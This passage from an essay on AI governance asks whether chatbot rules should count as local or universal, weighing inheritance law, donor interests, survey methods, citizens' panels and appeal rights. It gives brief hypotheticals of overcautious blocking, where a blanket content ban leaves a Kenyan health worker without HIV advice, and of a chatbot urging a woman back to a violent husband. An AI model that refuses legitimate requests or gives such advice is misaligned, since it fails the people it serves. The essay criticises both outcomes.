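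Answering the inheritance question mostly requires accurate knowledge of local law. If there is no will and no other heirs, a brother and sister in Germany or China normally receive equal shares. In Egypt, a Muslim daughter normally receives half as much as her brother. An assistant that gave her the German answer because it seemed fairer could cost her money. An assistant that hid the inequality would also fail her if she wanted to know whether her father could have arranged his estate differently.

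Even within one country, the law can differ for a religious minority. In 2019 a Cairo court accepted the argument of Huda Nasrallah, a Christian lawyer, that Christian rules should apply to her family, and allowed her to inherit the same share as her brothers. An assistant that treated all Egyptians as Muslims would have told her she was entitled to half as much as each brother.

### Who gains from calling a rule local or universal

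Governments and companies can use the labels "local" and "universal" to protect their own interests. A government can answer foreign critics of its censorship by calling it part of the country's culture. A company can call its product policy universal safety, which lets it sell the same model everywhere without explaining itself in each country. Suppose a company blocks all sexual content because its largest market demands it, and describes the block as child protection. A health worker in Kenya who asks how teenagers can avoid HIV may get no answer.

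Donors can have reasons to favor either universal or local rules. A philanthropist who worries about catastrophic risks may fund work on universal rules, while a cloud company may fund work on digital sovereignty because it hopes to sell "sovereign" computing. SAIIA cites a Stanford survey of such products, which found that most only rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Supporters of layered standards can have a stake too. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the cloud company Oracle.

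Having an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. A company may profit from a rule against helping with weapons and still be right to support it. But such interests are a reason to ask for evidence and whether the body that collects it is independent. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* proposes judging standards bodies by their freedom from undue influence, the quality and breadth of their expertise, and the balance between experts and democratic control.

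A standards body could pass one of these tests and fail another. A committee of engineers with no donors may know nothing about how Egyptian Christians view inheritance. A government institute may run an excellent survey of those views and then have to hide the results because a minister dislikes them. A standards body therefore needs both financial independence and a good claim to represent people.

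### Evidence for a claim to speak for local values

Even a careful claim about a country's values can go out of date. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights largely upheld Ireland's abortion ban, partly because it accepted that the ban reflected the profound moral views of the Irish people. Earlier referendums supported this, and the Court thought newer opinion polls were not enough to show a change. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to reflect the population, recommended much wider access to abortion. The next year, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. A standards body should therefore let its evidence about local values expire after a set period, perhaps five years, and gather new evidence before renewing a rule based on it.

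A representative survey is a good start, but it needs enough people from minorities to measure their views. A random sample of 1,000 people measures national opinion to within about three percentage points. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the sample will include only about 50 of its members, and the margin of error for them will be about 14 points. Interviewing 400 members would reduce it to about five.

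Where people hide their opinions out of fear, researchers can use a *list experiment*. They show half the respondents a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to say whether they do. In a 2024 study of China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. In list experiments, the figure was between 50% and 70%.

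People answer surveys quickly, so a standards body also needs a *citizens' panel* for difficult rules. It would choose members by lottery, pay them, and let them question experts before they make a recommendation. The organiser can still steer the panel by choosing the experts and questions. To limit this, groups on opposite sides should each choose some of the experts, and the body should publish what the members heard.

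Suppose a national body wants chatbots to encourage married couples to reconcile, and a religious charity paid for the research. In a survey, 70% of people support the rule, but only 30% of divorced women do. A citizens' panel hears from women's shelters and recommends an exception for violence. The body would have missed the need for this exception if it had looked only at the national figure. It should also publish the charity's role, since readers might want to know who chose the survey questions.

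For *minority protection*, the standards body should count minorities accurately, publish how a rule would affect each group, and check the rule against the rights that the country has accepted, because a majority can't give up other people's rights for them. Minority groups should choose their own representatives, because a ministry can usually find one spokesman who agrees with it.

Some mistakes will appear only after a rule takes effect, so people need a *right of appeal*. A woman whose chatbot urged her to return to a violent husband should be able to challenge the rule behind that advice before someone who doesn't work for the standards body. That person should have to decide by a deadline and give reasons in public, and should be able to suspend the rule. Formal standards bodies offer much less. The four countries could appeal over Microsoft's file format because ISO and the IEC accept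 appeals from national bodies, but ordinary users had no such right.

These requirements would be excessive for a standard on file names or record-keeping, but they are appropriate for a rule that controls what people can learn or how a system treats them. A freely elected parliament that passes such a rule can itself claim democratic authority, although a general election reveals little about what voters want from chatbots. Where elections and surveys aren't free, a standards body may be unable to find out what citizens think. It should then describe the rule as a government requirement rather than a local value.

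Companies should meet a similar standard. Before a company calls a safety rule universal, it should show that the harm crosses borders or that the rule protects a right that nearly all states accept. It should also publish how many legitimate requests the rule blocks in each language, and have experts outside its home country check its reasoning. The health worker in Kenya should be able to appeal too.
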